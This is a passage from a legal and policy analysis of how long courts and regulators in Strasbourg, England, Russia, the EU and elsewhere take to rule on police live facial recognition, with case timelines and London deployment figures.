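| *Glukhin* (Russia) | 23 August 2019: protest on the underground | 31 January 2020 | 4 July 2023 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| *Thompson and Carlo* (UK) | 23 February 2024: wrongful stop | 24 May 2024 | 21 April 2026 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The two English facial recognition cases were the quickest, but neither has reached the Supreme Court. *Bridges* ended in the Court of Appeal, and Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo have so far had a ruling only from the High Court.

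Glukhin reached Strasbourg quickly because the Russian courts rejected his case quickly. The European Court of Human Rights records that the Moscow City Court rejected his appeal five weeks after his conviction, and he applied to Strasbourg three months later. John Catt spent more than four years in three British courts, which examined his complaint carefully and disagreed. The Strasbourg stage took 3.4 years in both cases. Careful national courts can therefore delay a Strasbourg ruling, although they also give the claimant a real chance of winning at home.

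Catt's case gives a rough idea of how long the London dispute could last. It took almost three years to go from the High Court to a Supreme Court judgment. If Thompson and Carlo appealed at the same pace, lost, and then applied to Strasbourg, they could expect a judgment there around the end of 2032. By then the Metropolitan Police would have been using live facial recognition for 16 years.

### Moscow's cameras and Glukhin's case

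In September 2017 Moscow had just over 3,000 cameras equipped with live facial recognition. By 1 September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, so the city had equipped an average of nearly 160 cameras a day over those three years. By 2022 there were more than 220,000.

The early figure may overstate police use of the system, because the mayor's office also reported tests of live facial recognition in 2019. If so, the later growth was even faster.

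Glukhin applied to Strasbourg in January 2020, and seven months later the whole network had facial recognition. Even a ruling within a year would have come too late to influence the installation. The delay mattered more for the people police later identified with the cameras.

The delay may also have lost Glukhin his compensation. Russia had generally paid compensation before 2022, but it banned carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. To avoid the ban, the Chamber would have had to rule by mid-December 2021, less than two years after he applied.

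### London from 2016 to the end of 2026

The High Court ruled on the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in April 2026, about ten years after the force first used the technology and more than six years after its full launch in January 2020.

Those figures exaggerate the legal vacuum, because the Court of Appeal decided *Bridges* seven months after the full launch. From August 2020 London's police knew that they needed clear rules on watchlists and locations. Page, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, counts the 2026 case as only the second major court challenge to the technology in England and Wales. It came five years and eight months after *Bridges*, a gap that *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, calls "a mind-bendingly long time" in AI.

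According to the High Court judgment, police scanned 1,707,194 faces in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. At that rate, the force would have scanned about four million faces between adopting the policy and the judgment on it. Campbell-Lange, in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*, reports more than one million in Westminster alone in 2025. The police say the technology has helped them arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

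Nine weeks after the judgment, the force announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, moving beyond the vans that Thompson and Carlo had mainly complained about. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) links the decision to the Croydon pilot and the court's approval of the policy. The force also plans to install cameras in six more areas within a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed in West End* (2026).

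More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras during the pilot, and police made 173 arrests, SC Media reported. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Metropolitan Police reported one arrest every 35 minutes, which implies about 100 hours of scanning in six months, so the fixed cameras were off most of the time. The West End cameras will also operate only while officers are present, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

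The West End cameras could still operate on a very different scale. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, writes that dozens of cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. If so, they would scan as many faces within a few days as the entire Croydon pilot did. That seems high for cameras that run only during deployments, so the figure may describe the busiest days.

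Three other expansions followed in the second half of 2026:

- In August, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street. The installation was due in December, according to the news digest Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).
- British Transport Police, a separate force, extended its own trial to Underground stations, as it announced in British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.
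- In November, the Metropolitan Police began its six-month trial of facial recognition on officers' phones, which Privacy International (2026) reported. It should end around May 2027.

No English court has ruled on fixed cameras or the phone app. A claimant who challenged either in January 2027 and waited as long as Thompson and Carlo did would get a first judgment in late 2028.

### Budapest had 102 days

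Hungary's parliament passed its law on banned marches on 18 March 2025, and Budapest Pride took place on 28 June. That left 102 days to get a court ruling on the facial recognition power before the march. The fastest case in the table took more than six times as long.

The EU court ruled in April 2026, ten months after the march, in a case the European Commission had brought in December 2022 over a 2021 law. The ruling led prosecutors to drop the charges against the organisers before trial, but it came too late to help people who had to decide in June 2025 whether to risk being identified and fined.

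### Where the time goes

Claimants must use national remedies before applying to Strasbourg, which can add years if they lose in the national courts. In *Catt*, the national proceedings took more than half of the total time.

The backlog in Strasbourg adds to the wait. It peaked at more than 150,000 applications in 2011, while *Roman Zakharov* was pending, and stood at about 60,000 at the end of 2024. In 2012 the member states said the Court should be able to decide within a year whether to ask a government to respond to a complaint, and to rule within two more years. *Glukhin* took 3.4 years, close to that target. A Grand Chamber rehearing adds more time, almost three years in *Big Brother Watch*, where the first judgment had already taken five.

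The main hearing took up only two days of the London case. The claimants filed their challenge to the new policy in November 2024, and a judge gave them permission to proceed five months later. The court held a hearing about evidence in July 2025 and issued directions in September. The main hearing took place in January 2026, and the judgment followed twelve weeks later.

Both sides contributed to the delay. The claimants had to redraft their case when the police rewrote the policy. The two sides then exchanged expert reports and witness statements in what the judges compared to "a game of ping pong", and the court refused to admit most of this evidence.

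Another cause is that English judges rule on what police are doing now. In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal said that it was neither necessary nor helpful to consider hypothetical future uses. The High Court followed this in 2026 when it declined to consider permanent cameras or Carlo's concern that the authorities could upgrade ordinary street cameras in London to recognise faces.

Judges have good reason for this restraint, because they can't know what rules or watchlists a future system would use. But it means that every new type of deployment needs a new claimant and a new case. Moscow had already done what Carlo feared, across the whole city and within three years, so a change like that may be complete before judges consider it real.

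The Strasbourg Court has been somewhat more willing to consider future uses of technology, as it did with the custody photograph in *Gaughran*. In *S. and Marper* it also considered that stored genetic information might be used in new and harmful ways. An English judge could apply the same reasoning to a camera already on a lamppost that needs only a software update to run facial recognition.

### Are there faster routes?

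The Strasbourg Court can tell a government to do something, or refrain from it, while a case is pending. These interim measures are binding, but the Court reserves them for an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and mostly uses them to stop deportations that could lead to death or torture. Protesters could argue that facial recognition causes irreparable harm because officials would already have learned their politics, and because people who stayed away from a march could not attend it later. A government would answer that it can delete the data and pay compensation. The Court would probably agree with the government unless police planned to arrest people for attending.

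Such an order also works only if the government obeys it. In December 2021 the Court told Russia to suspend the dissolution of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights group, but a Russian court confirmed the dissolution two months later.

The Court can also give priority to cases in which someone's life, health or liberty is at risk. Complaints about privacy or protest normally rank well below these. Since 2021 it has also tried to speed up cases that raise significant new issues or could change a country's law. A complaint about facial recognition at a march should qualify, but the applicant might still wait two or three years.

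The EU Court of Justice can be much faster when the Commission asks for an interim order. In July 2017 it told Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest a week after the Commission sued. Poland kept logging until November, when the court threatened to fine it at least €100,000 a day. Such an order could have suspended Hungary's facial recognition power before Pride, but the Commission did not sue over it.

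The EU court usually takes longer to answer questions from national judges. Its ruling on HW, the Paris protest organiser, came almost six years after police detained him.

National courts have the best record of acting quickly. French law lets people ask a judge for an urgent order when an authority seriously and obviously breaches a fundamental freedom, and the first judge has 48 hours to decide. La Quadrature du Net used this procedure against police drones during the first Covid lockdown, and in May 2020 the Conseil d'État ordered Paris police to stop using them to monitor compliance with lockdown rules. In December 2020, in another urgent case, it ordered police to stop filming demonstrations with drones. These orders changed what police did within weeks or months. But the court objected mainly to the missing legal basis, and in January 2022 parliament passed a law that supplied one.

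English judges can also act quickly. In October 2019 the Metropolitan Police banned Extinction Rebellion's protests throughout London. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful 23 days later, after the protests had ended. A judge can grant an injunction before the full hearing, but must weigh the harm to the claimant against the public interest in letting police work. A court that regards a scan as a negligible interference is unlikely to stop one in advance, and no English court has done so in a reported case.

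Protesters seeking faster decisions could cite *Bączkowski*, the case about the banned march in Warsaw. The Strasbourg Court found a separate violation there because the organisers could not get a final decision before the day of the march. It reasoned that the timing of a political event can be crucial to its meaning. There is a good argument that surveillance serious enough to keep people away also requires a remedy that works before the event, but the Court has not yet extended the rule that far.

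Data protection authorities have a mixed record:

- Italy's authority intervened before deployment. In spring 2021 it refused to approve a live facial recognition system that the interior ministry wanted for police. One of its concerns was that the system would scan people at political demonstrations.
- Hamburg's authority acted afterwards. Police had built a database of face templates from footage of the protests against the G20 summit of July 2017. The authority ordered them to delete it in December 2018, but a court overturned the order ten months later. Police deleted the database in 2020, when they no longer needed it.
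- Austria's authority also acted afterwards. Its decision for the climate protester in Vienna became public more than three years after police had photographed him, about as long as Glukhin waited for the Strasbourg Court. Part of that time passed before the protester knew about the search.

Italy's example is the most useful because the police had to ask the regulator first. A regulator with the power to refuse a system can prevent the lag between deployment and a ruling, but one that waits for complaints faces much the same delays as a court.

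Campaigners in Britain often have to rely on persuasion. In August 2026, eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out of live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). A letter costs almost nothing and can reach the police before deployment begins, but they are free to ignore it.

### What is pending in Strasbourg

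There is no publicly known Strasbourg application against a current member state over police facial recognition. Unpublicised applications may exist, because the Court usually publishes details of a case only when it asks the government to respond.

The best-known application besides Glukhin's also came from Moscow. In 2020 the activist Alyona Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov complained to the Court about facial recognition cameras at a rally in September 2019. Their case concerned the scanning of a crowd, a question *Glukhin* left open. It is unclear whether the Court has decided the case. A ruling could guide other countries even though Russia would not obey it.

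The London case is the most likely source of a new application to the Strasbourg court, but Thompson and Carlo first need permission to appeal in England. National courts could get guidance sooner through an optional protocol to the Convention, which lets the highest courts of participating countries ask the Strasbourg judges for an advisory opinion. The first opinion, requested by France's Court of Cassation in a surrogacy case, took less than six months. The United Kingdom has not joined the protocol, but France has, and its highest courts could ask about searches of protest footage.

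### One ruling can cover many deployments

Comparing a single judgment with thousands of cameras can understate the courts' influence, because police have to apply a ruling to later deployments. After *Bridges*, no force in England and Wales could lawfully let officers put anyone they liked on a watchlist. Without that ruling, the Metropolitan Police might well have written looser rules for the 130 deployments that followed its new policy. *Glukhin* took almost four years and concerned one man, but it can likewise help a protester in any of the 46 member states.

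A late ruling can still help when the violation is ongoing. Catt won 14 years after police first recorded him at a protest, but the records still existed, so the judgment could affect what happened to them. A late ruling could do the same for a database of marchers' faces. Delay does the most damage when the harm is tied to a particular date, as it was for people who were afraid to attend Budapest Pride.

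This reply is weaker if police do not apply the ruling or if they change their methods. The Metropolitan Police took four years after *Bridges* to replace its policy, and its officers now have fixed cameras and phones that no court has considered. A precedent can also favour the police, as the April 2026 judgment does until a higher court disagrees.

If the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in 2027 or 2028, the West End cameras would probably have been running for a year or more. The force would have to rewrite its policy before using them again, but would not have to take them down.
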